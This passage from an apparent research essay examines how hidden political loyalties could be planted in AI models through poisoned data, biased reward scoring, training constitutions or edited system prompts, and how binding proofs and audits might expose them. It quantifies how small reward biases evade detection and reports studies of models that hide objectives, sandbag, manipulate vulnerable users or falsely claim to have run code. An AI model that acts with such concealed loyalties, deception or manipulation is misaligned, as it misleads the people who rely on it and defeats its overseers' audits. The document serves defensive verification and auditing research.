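A proof of the first equation confirms that the supplier started from W₁, but not what W₁ contains. For that, the verifier also needs a proof of the second equation and has to ask the same questions about D₁. The verifier has to repeat this for each earlier run, back to the one that started from random weights. For most openly published models, the data for that run is enormous, and the company that trained the model may never have released it.

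Later training might remove an inherited loyalty, but this is not guaranteed. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also cite an earlier study in which backdoors survived safety training and were more likely to survive it in larger models. Neither result is about loyalties.

The risk depends heavily on how long a loyalty survives. In a hypothetical line of five models, each trained from the one before, every training run has a 1% chance of introducing a loyalty. If loyalties always survive later runs, the fifth model has about a 4.9% chance of having one. If each later run has a 50% chance of removing an inherited loyalty, the chance is about 1.9%.

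A loyalty might also pass from one model to another through text. Developers increasingly train models on examples that other models wrote. A commitment fixes the content of these examples but does not establish which model wrote them or whether that model had a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each example and taking particular care with text from the model being trained, since subliminal learning works best when a model learns from its own outputs. Forethought suggests extra caution with data generated midway through training, and adding it only after tracking its origin and vetting it.

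Once the record names the model that wrote the training text, the verifier has to check how that model was trained too. A training run normally has one set of starting weights, but it can use text from many models. If a developer uses text from five models, and each of those learned from the text of five others, the verifier has 30 models to check within two generations. Some may belong to competitors who have no reason to cooperate, and some may no longer exist.

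The search for poisoned data often depends on another model, because nobody can read a large dataset by hand. Lamerton and Roger used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their monitor. If an attacker had made that monitor loyal to the same politician, it might have rated the poisoned conversations as harmless. A developer that uses an AI monitor to check its data therefore also needs a reason to trust the monitor, and proof of which files the monitor was trained on would not be enough.

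## Loyalties planted through reward signals and written instructions

An insider can plant a loyalty without supplying any examples of it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the engineer in the ministry case had controlled the scoring instead of the writing samples, they could have made briefings that favour the deputy minister score slightly higher than equally good ones that don't. An investigator who later went through the training files would find prompts, the model's replies and scores, but no document stating the preference.

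### From a small bonus to a habit

A model trained only to raise its score often ends up producing odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each prompt x, training adjusts the probabilities π of the possible replies to maximise

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ holds the starting model's probabilities, KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off, derived by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

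π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) ÷ β),

where r(x,y) is the score of reply y to prompt x. Each reply keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A bonus b therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(b ÷ β).

Suppose the bonus is 0.5, β is 0.1, and all other replies score the same. The odds of the reply that earns the bonus grow by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. If the starting model gave that reply 0.1% of the time, its odds rise from about 0.001 to 0.149, so the trained model gives it about 12.9% of the time.

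These values are invented, and real penalties can be weaker. *TRACER* (2026), which trained an eight-billion-parameter model to use tools and record the sources behind each sentence of its answers, used a β of 0.02. Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters, so a much smaller bonus would have the same effect there:

| Bonus | Reply that started at 0.1%, β = 0.1 | Reply that started at 50%, β = 0.1 | Reply that started at 0.1%, β = 0.02 | Reply that started at 50%, β = 0.02 |
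|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12% | 55% | 0.27% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 73% | 12.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The columns that start at 50% are closer to the ministry's case. A briefing about a dispute between two departments will often lean towards one of them, so an honest model might favour the deputy minister's department about half the time. A bonus far too small to make a rare reply common can turn that even split into a consistent bias.

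The bonus can also depend on the prompt. If it applies only to quarrels over money, the formula predicts no change on other subjects. The developer's charts might not show the bonus either. If such quarrels make up one prompt in 1,000, a bonus of 0.5 raises the average score by at most 0.0005. With an ordinary standard deviation of 0.2, the average score of 10,000 replies has a random error of about 0.002, four times as large.

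However, the formula describes an ideal end point, at which training has set the probabilities for each prompt separately. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, so a preference learned in one context can spread to others, as it did in one of the variants Lamerton and Roger trained. Real runs also stop before reaching that end point. The reinforcement learning in *TRACER*, for example, lasted 200 steps.

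Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen replies that the model actually produces. If the favoured reply appears once in 1,000 attempts, and only on a subject that comes up once in 1,000 prompts, a run that generates 200,000 replies has about an 18% chance of producing it at least once. The 12.9% in the example would then be out of reach. This problem does not arise for a slant that the model already shows half the time, which suggests that a biased reward is better suited to tilting a model's judgement than to teaching it an elaborate new behaviour.

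### Who controls the score

The simplest reward signal comes from people who compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. An attacker could try to recruit these raters, but Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, considers this unlikely because the raters are anonymous, bribing them would probably leave a paper trail, and the attacker could not realistically do all the rating alone. He recommends keeping raters anonymous so that they remain hard to recruit.

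An insider may not need to recruit anybody, because raters work from written guidelines, and whoever writes the guidelines can influence all the raters at once. The developer can hash the finished ratings so that nobody can change them later unnoticed. The hash covers which reply each rater chose but not why, and it covers the guidelines only if the developer includes them in the declared run.

People can't score every reply in a large run, so developers often use their comparisons to train a reward model, which then does the scoring. A common method fits the scores so that

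P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Under this formula, a slight bias among the raters can become a strong bias in the final model. If raters choose the deputy minister's side in 62% of otherwise even comparisons, the reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.5 between the two sides. With a β of 0.1 and no rescaling, that gap would move the trained model from taking the deputy minister's side half the time to taking it 99.3% of the time. A reviewer who saw that 62 of 100 ratings favored one side might reasonably attribute this to chance or to the merits of the replies.

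A reward model is also trained, so its provenance raises the same question as the main model's. A proof that the developer used a particular reward model doesn't show what that model rewards. A second proof could show that the reward model came from its own declared training run, but the data declared for that run might include biased ratings. Reward models also commonly start from a previously trained language model, which adds another run for the verifier to examine.

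Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) show in *VRMaaS* that a cryptographic proof can currently establish that a score came from a committed reward model, for a particular request and with particular settings. They tested their system on models of one, three and eight billion parameters. A proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to generate and 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check. The system detected every substitution they tried, such as attaching a valid score to the wrong request.

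The proof applies to a version of the reward model converted to simpler arithmetic. This version agreed with the original on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons. Liao and colleagues intend the system for delayed audits and payments, because generating proofs is slow. Proving 200,000 scores one after another, even at 49.8 seconds each, would take about 115 days. Many machines could share the work, or a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample. The proof does not show whether the scores are fair, and Liao and colleagues state that they do not claim to prove that the reward model is "well trained, unbiased, or aligned".

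A program can score some tasks, for example by running a model's code against a set of tests. In *TRACER*, the reward falls to zero if the answer is wrong or its source records fail a check. Engineers who write these programs can change what they reward, but a program is easier to inspect than a reward model, and a commitment can fix its exact text. Banerjee lists tampering with such training environments as a possible route to a secret loyalty, but writes that he isn't sure how it would work in practice. It is hard to see how a test of whether a sum is correct could favour a politician. Programs are also poorly suited to judging briefings, where the ministry's problem arose.

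For open-ended work, developers can have another AI model act as a judge and score the replies according to a written prompt. Anyone who can edit the prompt or replace the judge can change the scores. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that AI feedback moves the burden of checking from the raters to the written principles. It recommends putting the principles and the judge under version control and retesting the judge whenever either changes.

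A judge can also have a hidden flaw. Bowers and colleagues reported in 2026 that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier built to enforce written safety rules. The classifier lost so little of its general robustness that testers could miss the change. It screened content rather than scoring replies for training, but a developer could use a similar model as a judge. The hash of the judge's prompt would be the same whether or not the judge had a backdoor.

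### Experiments with corrupted feedback

Researchers have deliberately corrupted feedback in several experiments. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models in eight scenarios. In one type of attack, corrupted comparisons between responses taught a model to mention a chosen subject, such as a company or a politician, when a trigger was present. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, and the effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the share of corrupted data. Some models also responded to triggers absent from the corrupted data, which would make it harder for an investigator to work out from the data when a loyalty will show.

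Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) came closer to a political slant in *Best-of-Venom*. They added corrupted comparisons to two widely used preference datasets, making up 1% to 5% of the data. The resulting models mentioned a chosen subject and spoke of it favourably or unfavourably, as intended. Promoting a subject resembles the bias in the ministry's briefings, but a model can do it without judging what would help the person being promoted.

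Neither experiment isolates the effect of a biased score. *PoisonBench* mainly used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Best-of-Venom*, the corrupted comparisons could also affect an earlier stage of fine-tuning, where the model learned directly from the preferred replies. In both cases, a person could have found the favoured text in the training files, much like the poisoned fine-tuning examples described earlier.

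An older experiment followed the corruption from the reward model to the final model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to make a model answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on replies with the trigger from about 75% to 44%, but the backdoor generally did not carry over to the final model unless they corrupted around 5%. The final model learns only from the scores of replies it produces, so a flaw in the reward model may have little effect if those replies rarely expose it.

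Corrupting 5% of a large set of ratings would be hard for an outside attacker. It would be easier for an insider who writes the rating guidelines or the judge's prompt, because one edit there can affect every relevant comparison. The experiment therefore supports Banerjee's doubts about bribing raters but offers less reassurance about the people who manage them.

Developers can also collect feedback from ordinary users, which lets outsiders influence training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) simulated a single attacker who could only send prompts and vote on the replies. After training on this feedback, the models more often repeated false information and wrote code with security flaws, even for users who had not asked for either. A developer could truthfully declare every vote used in training, even if some came from such an attacker.

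A loyalty also has to appear in the right circumstances and stay hidden in others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that feedback alone can teach a model to be selective. The researchers trained models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. This is fairly strong evidence that a reward can produce conditional behaviour that nobody specified or wrote examples of, although the models were pursuing approval and not serving a principal.

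These experiments show that corrupted feedback can teach a model to promote a subject, respond to a trigger, or treat some users differently. None of them used reinforcement learning to plant a loyalty as broad as the one Lamerton and Roger planted with fine-tuning data. It is still uncertain whether a reward could combine these behaviors into a lasting secret loyalty.

### Why binding is weakest here

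In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of the training text during the run, so the developer can't hash that text in advance. The 2023 protocol by Choi and colleagues therefore does not apply. They extend their seed rule to data that arrives in batches, with a new seed for each batch, but the rule works only if the trainer chooses every example before knowing the weights it will be used to train. When the model writes its replies, the trainer already has those weights and could select or alter the replies accordingly.

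A complete proof of a reinforcement-learning step would have to show that the current model wrote the replies, that the declared scorer scored them, and that the developer computed the new weights from exactly those replies and scores. Existing tools cover parts of this. The proofs by Liao and colleagues concern the scores.

The program described by Liu and Sharma covers the calculation of new weights. They present it as suitable for any self-contained update of a model's weights, so it could presumably record the replies and scores used in each update, though the main experiments covered ordinary language-model training, not reinforcement learning. Such a record would not establish where the replies and scores came from. An insider who changed a few scores before they reached the update could still leave a consistent record.

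*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) draws a similar distinction for reinforcement-learning records. A chain of hashes can show that nobody edited a record afterwards, and replaying the recorded actions can show that they lead to the recorded results. Neither check shows that the claimed training procedure produced the record. The paper warns against merging these checks into a single audit score, since a high score could hide that one of them is missing.

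Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the open problems for their zero-knowledge design and outline what an extension would need. The developer would commit to the random seeds used to generate replies, so that the same weights would always produce the same text. A proof would then check that the stored replies match that text. The specification would also have to identify the frozen starting model used for the drift penalty (π₀ in the formula above).

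They propose handling the scores by putting a rule-based reward directly in the specification and giving a trained reward model its own commitment. They suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a program can check the answers and no reward model is needed. This is sensible engineering, but the first working version would cover the kind of reinforcement learning in which a political preference is hardest to hide. Proofs for models trained on human or AI judgements would come later.

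The design would also let a developer prove that the declared run did not include a particular stage, such as reinforcement learning. A verifier could then rule out a biased reward in that run, though this wouldn't help with the many assistants trained with reinforcement learning.

If all of these extensions worked, an insider could no longer secretly alter scores during the run. An insider who included a biased scorer in the declaration would still pass verification, but the verifier would know exactly which scorer shaped the model and could test it directly, for instance by swapping the names of two officials in a briefing and comparing the scores.

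Such a test could be powerful. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and unrelated factors give the difference in score between two versions of a briefing a standard deviation of 1. A verifier who already suspected the right official and the right kind of dispute would need about 32 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. Checking 100,000 combinations of officials and situations would require a stricter threshold to avoid thousands of false alarms. The verifier would then need about 140 pairs per combination, or 14 million in all, which a computer could plausibly score. The test would still miss a bias in a situation that nobody thought to include.

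### Instructions used during training

A constitution, or model specification, sets out how a model should behave, and it can be some of the most influential material in a training run even if it is only a few pages long. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of replies according to written principles, then used its choices to train a preference model whose scores served as the reward. A sentence in the principles could therefore affect a very large number of scores without appearing in any of the text that the final model learned from.

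Developers can also train the effect of a prompt into the weights and then remove the prompt. The model first answers questions with the instructions in front of it. Training then teaches it to give similar answers without them. If p is the removed prompt, the aim is roughly

π(y|x) ≈ π₀(y|p, x).

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used this approach for safety rules in *Deliberative Alignment*. They generated example answers with the relevant rules in the prompt, removed the rules, and fine-tuned the model on the answers. A judge that could see the rules then helped score replies during reinforcement learning. They wanted the model to follow a safety policy without having to read it each time, but the same technique would work for harmful instructions.

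A commitment covers these instructions only if the developer includes them in the declared run. A removed prompt is easy to overlook because the developer may hash the answers it produced as training data and treat the prompt itself as earlier preparation. Someone who reads the answers might notice a pattern but could not compare it with the instruction that caused it. A more useful declaration would include every document used to generate or score the training text, along with the model that used it.

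Written principles are much easier to check than other training material because people can read all of them. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. With binding, a developer could prove that the published text was the one used in training, and many outsiders could then look for clauses that favour somebody. Banerjee recommends letting many employees read the constitution but only the alignment team edit it, with several people approving each change.

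Reading the instructions may not be enough to find a hidden loyalty, since a clause can favour one person without naming anyone. An instruction to give particular weight to the office responsible for the budget sounds reasonable, and a reviewer might approve it without knowing that the deputy minister runs that office. Banerjee also worries about instructions hidden in innocent-looking text. He expects that an attacker would first have to train the model to recognise them, so the attack would be partly in the weights and partly in the document.

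### Instructions added at deployment

If an employee adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to favour the deputy minister, the weights and their hash stay the same. The initial commitment in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also stay the same, because it covers only what goes into training.

A developer could extend binding to the prompt by having attested hardware sign the prompt's hash together with the hash of the weights. The ministry could then refuse answers from any other combination. In work on reward models, Liao and colleagues found that an ordinary proof of a model's calculation remained valid after they made six kinds of substitution in the information around it, including details of the request. A check on the weights alone would similarly miss a changed prompt, and it also doesn't cover any documents, tools or stored memories that the model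 consults while answering.

Even if the system prompt were signed, the signature would only confirm which instructions the model received. The ministry would have to read them to know whether they favoured anyone, and developers often keep system prompts confidential.

Banerjee thinks openly writing a loyalty into a system prompt is an implausible attack, because the attacker would have to change the prompt everywhere the model is used and stop colleagues from reading it and users from extracting it. He recommends requiring approval for every edit and giving the alignment team and the company's internal testers access to the prompt and its history. His argument is more convincing for a lasting conspiracy than for a change that needs to work for only a few hours. It also assumes controls that a company may not have, as several incidents at xAI in 2025 suggest.

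### The changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for xAI's Grok 3 contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added it without approval, believing it would help, The Verge reported. xAI removed the instruction. It would have benefited Musk, who owned the company, and Trump, but nothing in Babuschkin's account suggests that either had asked for it.

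A second incident began on 14 May 2025, when Grok's account on X started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. The next day, xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

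In both cases, insiders changed a model's instructions in ways that affected its political answers, though neither case proves a secret loyalty. Users discovered the February instruction by asking about it, and the May change was clumsy enough to show up in conversations about other subjects. A subtler instruction, such as one active only when two officials disagreed about money, might have lasted longer. According to xAI, the changes were to the prompt, so a certificate for the weights would have been equally valid before, during and after each incident.

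Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for another such instruction, but they have to trust that the published version is the one in use. Code outside the published prompts can also add instructions. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the underlying model, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. The update served no obvious principal, but it shows that a complete record of deployment instructions has to include more than a single prompt file.

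Grok 4's searches for Musk's views came to light the same month. xAI said that the model, when asked for its own opinion, had reasoned that it was a product of xAI and searched for what the company or Musk had said. This explanation did not involve an instruction to consult him. xAI then changed the system prompt to tell Grok to form its answers independently. An instruction like this can suppress a tendency without removing it from the weights, so the tendency may return if a customer runs the same weights under a different prompt.

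## What evidence bears on the absence of a loyalty

To find out whether its model favours anyone, the ministry needs somebody to examine the training data, the scoring, the instructions and the model itself. Binding doesn't replace that examination, but it lets the examiners confirm that they have the right files.

### What binding adds to an investigation

An auditor who asks for a model's training data usually has to trust the developer to provide the right files. With a commitment and a binding proof, the auditor can check that the ministry's model was trained on those files, except for undeclared changes too small for the checks to detect.

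Forethought thinks its three basic protections (data records, swap prevention and audits) together give defenders a strong advantage. Without data records, it expects the other two to be insufficient against catastrophic poisoning in the long run. Audits alone are weaker still, because they don't prevent a swap. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier developers were relying on audits alone.

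Banerjee and Aarne argue that finding the training examples behind a known behaviour is easier than filtering out every kind of poisoned data. After the clerk's complaint, investigators could collect every training example about quarrels over money and count how many favour each side. If 50 briefings favour the deputy minister and all came from one engineer's account, that engineer becomes a suspect. Investigators could then repeat the fine-tuning without those briefings, ideally several times with different random seeds, to see whether the slant disappears. An engineer who expects such an investigation may decide not to plant a loyalty in the first place.

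Most of these benefits require more than a published hash. If the developer deletes the file, the hash shows only that a file once existed. Reading the data requires the developer to disclose it to at least one independent person. Tracing a loyalty requires the developer to keep the files, perhaps for years, along with a log of who added each one. Repeating the training also requires the starting weights, code and settings.

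Deterrence depends on who controls the archive. A chief executive who can have it deleted has less to fear than a junior engineer. The ministry could ask the developer to deposit a copy with an outside custodian.

### Proving something about data without showing it

A developer that won't disclose its data may still be able to prove limited claims about it. For example, the zero-knowledge design, which has not been built, would let the developer prove what fraction of a random sample of the data a public classifier flags.

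In an invented dataset of one billion documents, 250 are poisoned and the verifier samples one million. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%.

For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to sample about 12 million documents.

If the sample of one million contains no poisoned documents, the dataset may still contain some. With b poisoned documents in the dataset, the chance of missing them all is about e^(−b/1,000), which falls to 5% when b is about 3,000. The verifier can say with 95% confidence that the dataset contains fewer than about 3,000 poisoned documents. That limit is 12 times the number that planted a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

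Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a looser calculation called Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any flagged fraction but is poorly suited to rare events. With no hits in a million samples, its 95% limit on the poisoned fraction is

√(ln 20 ÷ 2,000,000) ≈ 0.12%,

or about 1.2 million documents. An exact calculation for rare events would give the limit of 3,000, and nothing in the design appears to prevent its use.

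Both limits assume that the classifier recognises every poisoned document. If it recognises only 40%, roughly the AI monitor's rate on Lamerton and Roger's data, the chance of a hit falls from 22% to about 9.5%, and a sample with no hits is compatible with about 7,500 poisoned documents. A classifier that recognises none of them would miss them all even if it checked the whole dataset.

A classifier that wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms in the sample. If the proof reveals only the fraction of documents flagged, the verifier can't tell whether any of them is poisoned. Someone independent would have to read the flagged documents, so the developer would have to disclose at least those.

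Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough to check in full, so a verifier doesn't have to rely on a sample. But a classifier that checks one document at a time would probably pass the engineer's briefings, because each looks reasonable alone. A program that counted how often the briefings took each official's side could reveal the pattern. A developer could in principle prove the result of such a count without disclosing the briefings, but the verifier would first have to think to ask for it.

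### Searching the model for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of their model Claude a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they first taught the model about 52 fictional biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model's objective was to exploit these biases. The researchers then trained it to conceal this objective when questioned.

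Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Because the successful teams had both, their results don't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the interpretability tools that had previously succeeded on this task worked by leading the auditor back to the training data. Anthropic therefore tested a new tool on a model of this kind without giving the auditor any of that data. The tool consists of two copies of a model, one trained to describe the model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description has probably captured something real about the activity.

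Auditors with this tool uncovered the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors who had only other interpretability tools. The tool helped, but most attempts still failed. The descriptions can also be false, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. These rates are hard to compare with the success of the 2025 teams because the set-ups differed. Still, the results suggest that real training data helps an auditor a great deal, which is a good reason to want proof that the data is genuine.

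In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built an open copy of the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting the original model to continue a third-person description of its own behaviour had revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples, but the same technique almost never worked on the copy. One pattern of internal activity did appear when the copy exploited its biases, but the researchers don't know whether that pattern would have led an auditor to the objective.

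*Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second "honest persona" to the model, which reports on the main model's replies without affecting them. The persona identified the bias behind a reply, while the unmodified model never disclosed one. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model with its earlier version to find words that fine-tuning has made more likely. In a model trained on the same biases, it found "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), which relate to two different biases. This comparison is reliable only if the auditor has the genuine earlier version, which a bound training record can identify.

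### Wider tests of auditing tools

Testing a tool on a single model gives limited evidence of how well it works. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questions each model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right.

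Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse overall, though some helped with particular models.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Its average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour and then had fairly weak training against confessing. The rate was only 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. For that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The ministry's model also learned from examples of the behaviour, so the results for the hardest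 group may be the better guide.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one base model, then trained a small add-on that makes any such copy describe what it has learned. An investigator with this add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for theirs, so the lead may be small.

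The add-on was less effective when the behaviour was already in the base model. In two tests, models described the behaviour in 22% and 26% of replies when it was newly added, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had it. A loyalty inherited from an earlier run could therefore be harder to find with the add-on than one added by the latest fine-tuning. On the copy of the Marks model, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective behind them.

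Auditors usually don't know what activates a hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without this knowledge. The auditor trains the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but allows only a small fraction of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour tends to pick it up more readily than one that doesn't.

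The method was tested on five pairs of small models, in which one of each pair misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its replies. Ten standard attacks failed to distinguish the two models in each pair. Training 5% of the parameters did distinguish them, although one behaviour, leaving tasks unfinished, showed up more clearly at higher percentages. The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes pretended to have run code, and training 5% of its parameters produced 64% of the effect of full training for that behaviour. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found.

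An auditor could use this method on the ministry's model by training it on briefings that openly favour one senior official, then repeating the test for each of the others. If the model learned to favour the deputy minister much more readily than the others, that would be worth investigating. But the auditor would still have to guess what form the favouritism takes, and the model might learn about a prominent official faster for reasons unrelated to a hidden loyalty. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit. The closest they came to testing it on a loyalty was with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

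### When an audit finds nothing

A clean audit is evidence that a loyalty is absent only to the extent that the audit would have found one. If p is the chance of a loyalty beforehand, s is the chance that the audit detects it, and f is the chance that the audit wrongly accuses a clean model, the chance of a loyalty after a clean audit is

p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Starting from an invented 1% chance, the results are:

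| Detection rate | Chance of a loyalty, no false alarms | Chance of a loyalty, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.85% | 0.94% |
| 22% | 0.78% | 0.87% |
| 59% | 0.41% | 0.46% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.06% |

The first three detection rates roughly match three success rates: that of Anthropic's new tool without training data, the AuditBench average on the hardest models, and that of introspection adapters on AuditBench as a whole. These success rates are only rough stand-ins for detection rates, because each measures how often an auditor named a planted behaviour. In AuditBench, every model has a planted behaviour and the investigator always makes ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse a clean model.

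An auditor can estimate its detection rate by planting loyalties in test models and seeing how many a separate team finds. If the team finds 17 of 20, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least about 66%. This estimate applies only to loyalties like those in the test and to teams with the same access, time and tools. A rate measured with access to the weights and training data would be a poor guide to an audit that used only conversation, as the fourth team's failure in 2025 suggests. Lamerton and Roger's results are a reason for similar caution about narrow loyalties.

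Hidden behaviours in test models may also be too easy to detect. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short burst of fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerges more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can depend heavily on the details of this training, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A hidden loyalty is planted deliberately, but a patient insider could spread it across many stages of training.

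Negative results can also become outdated. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. When they later applied an introspection adapter to two of these models, 33% of replies described this kind of underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were hiding something else. An auditor with the original weights can repeat an old audit with better tools, and a commitment shows that the weights haven't changed in the meantime.

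### Whether defenders have the advantage

Banerjee argued in May 2026 that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than harmful aims that emerge by accident in training, because a secret loyalty has to serve somebody, whereas an accidental aim can take almost any form. He estimates about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to training counts. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them.

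Defenders with at least as much skill and computing power as the attacker can also plant loyalties themselves and study the traces. Banerjee admits that this is a fairly weak claim, since doing so only makes a matching detection method possible. Introspection adapters are an example of how it might work, because Shenoy and colleagues planted many behaviours to train a detector.

Banerjee also argues that attackers will probably direct AI systems to do the technical work, and will have to tell them what to do in ordinary language. Developers could then monitor the records of these conversations, which may be easier to understand than the work of a very capable AI. Catching a secret loyalty can also lead to the removal of the person behind it, whereas a harmful aim that arose by accident may return in the next training run. Banerjee accepts that this is less true of governments, which are harder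 to prosecute or keep out of a network.

The ministry's case doesn't fit all of these assumptions. A deputy minister would not appear on a list of 25 world leaders and technology executives, though the ministry could make its own list. The engineer wrote the briefings by hand, so there was no conversation with an AI researcher to monitor. Knowing the right name may still not be enough, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually missed the loyalty even after learning whom it served.

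Data that looks clean weakens some of Banerjee's arguments more than others. If a loyalty came from apparently harmless examples, investigators might confirm the loyalty but find no entry that explained it and no person to blame. Rehearsing the attack would help only if the defenders discovered the attacker's method. But a list of likely principals would still be useful, because an auditor can test the finished model for favouritism without knowing where the favouritism came from.

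There is some evidence that a model can reveal behavior that is hard to detect in its training data. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. The training examples were either harmless or encrypted, so a reader might have found nothing wrong with them. With the introspection adapter, seven of the nine models revealed at least once that they would comply with harmful requests. The method succeeded in 57.8% of attempts overall, though the models' answers never mentioned the encryption. However, these models had only lost a safeguard, which is much simpler than serving a principal.

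Banerjee's comparison seems right but limited. He doesn't claim that it makes loyalties easy to find, and he isn't confident that developers have the necessary monitoring and security in place.

### Separating duties and comparing suppliers

The developer could make it harder for a head of post-training to declare a harmful training stage as routine work by barring anyone who proposes a stage from approving the declaration that includes it. The approver should come from outside the team and have enough time and authority to refuse.

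A reviewer of reward definitions needs both the written rules and the ability to run the scorer on their own examples before training begins, including briefings with the officials' names swapped. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing the model at every major stage and keeping signed records of the results. If a slant first appeared after reinforcement learning, investigators would know from these records to start with the scoring.

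The developer can test its reviewers, as it would test a data filter, by occasionally giving them a scoring rule with hidden favouritism and counting how many notice. This would take time, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the measures they propose would slow developers enough to discourage adoption.

A buyer can get some protection without access to any developer's records. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy models from several developers and have employees use each model to check the others' work. If three models each had an independent 1% chance of favouring the deputy minister, the chance that at least two did would be about 0.03%. The real chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers may train on the same web pages, buy data from the same contractor or use text from the same AI model.

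Honest models will also disagree about departmental budgets, so one conflicting briefing is weak evidence of a hidden loyalty. But if one model took the deputy minister's side in 36 of 40 quarrels and the other two did so in about 20, the ministry would have good reason to investigate. Banerjee worries that the protection this comparison offers could disappear if one company's models became much better than everyone else's.

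The ministry can also limit the damage from a loyalty that nobody finds. Banerjee and Aarne recommend treating a model as untrusted even after it passes its audits, by monitoring its work and restricting what it can do alone. For budget disputes, the ministry could show each briefing to both departments before anyone decides.

### Reading a certificate line by line

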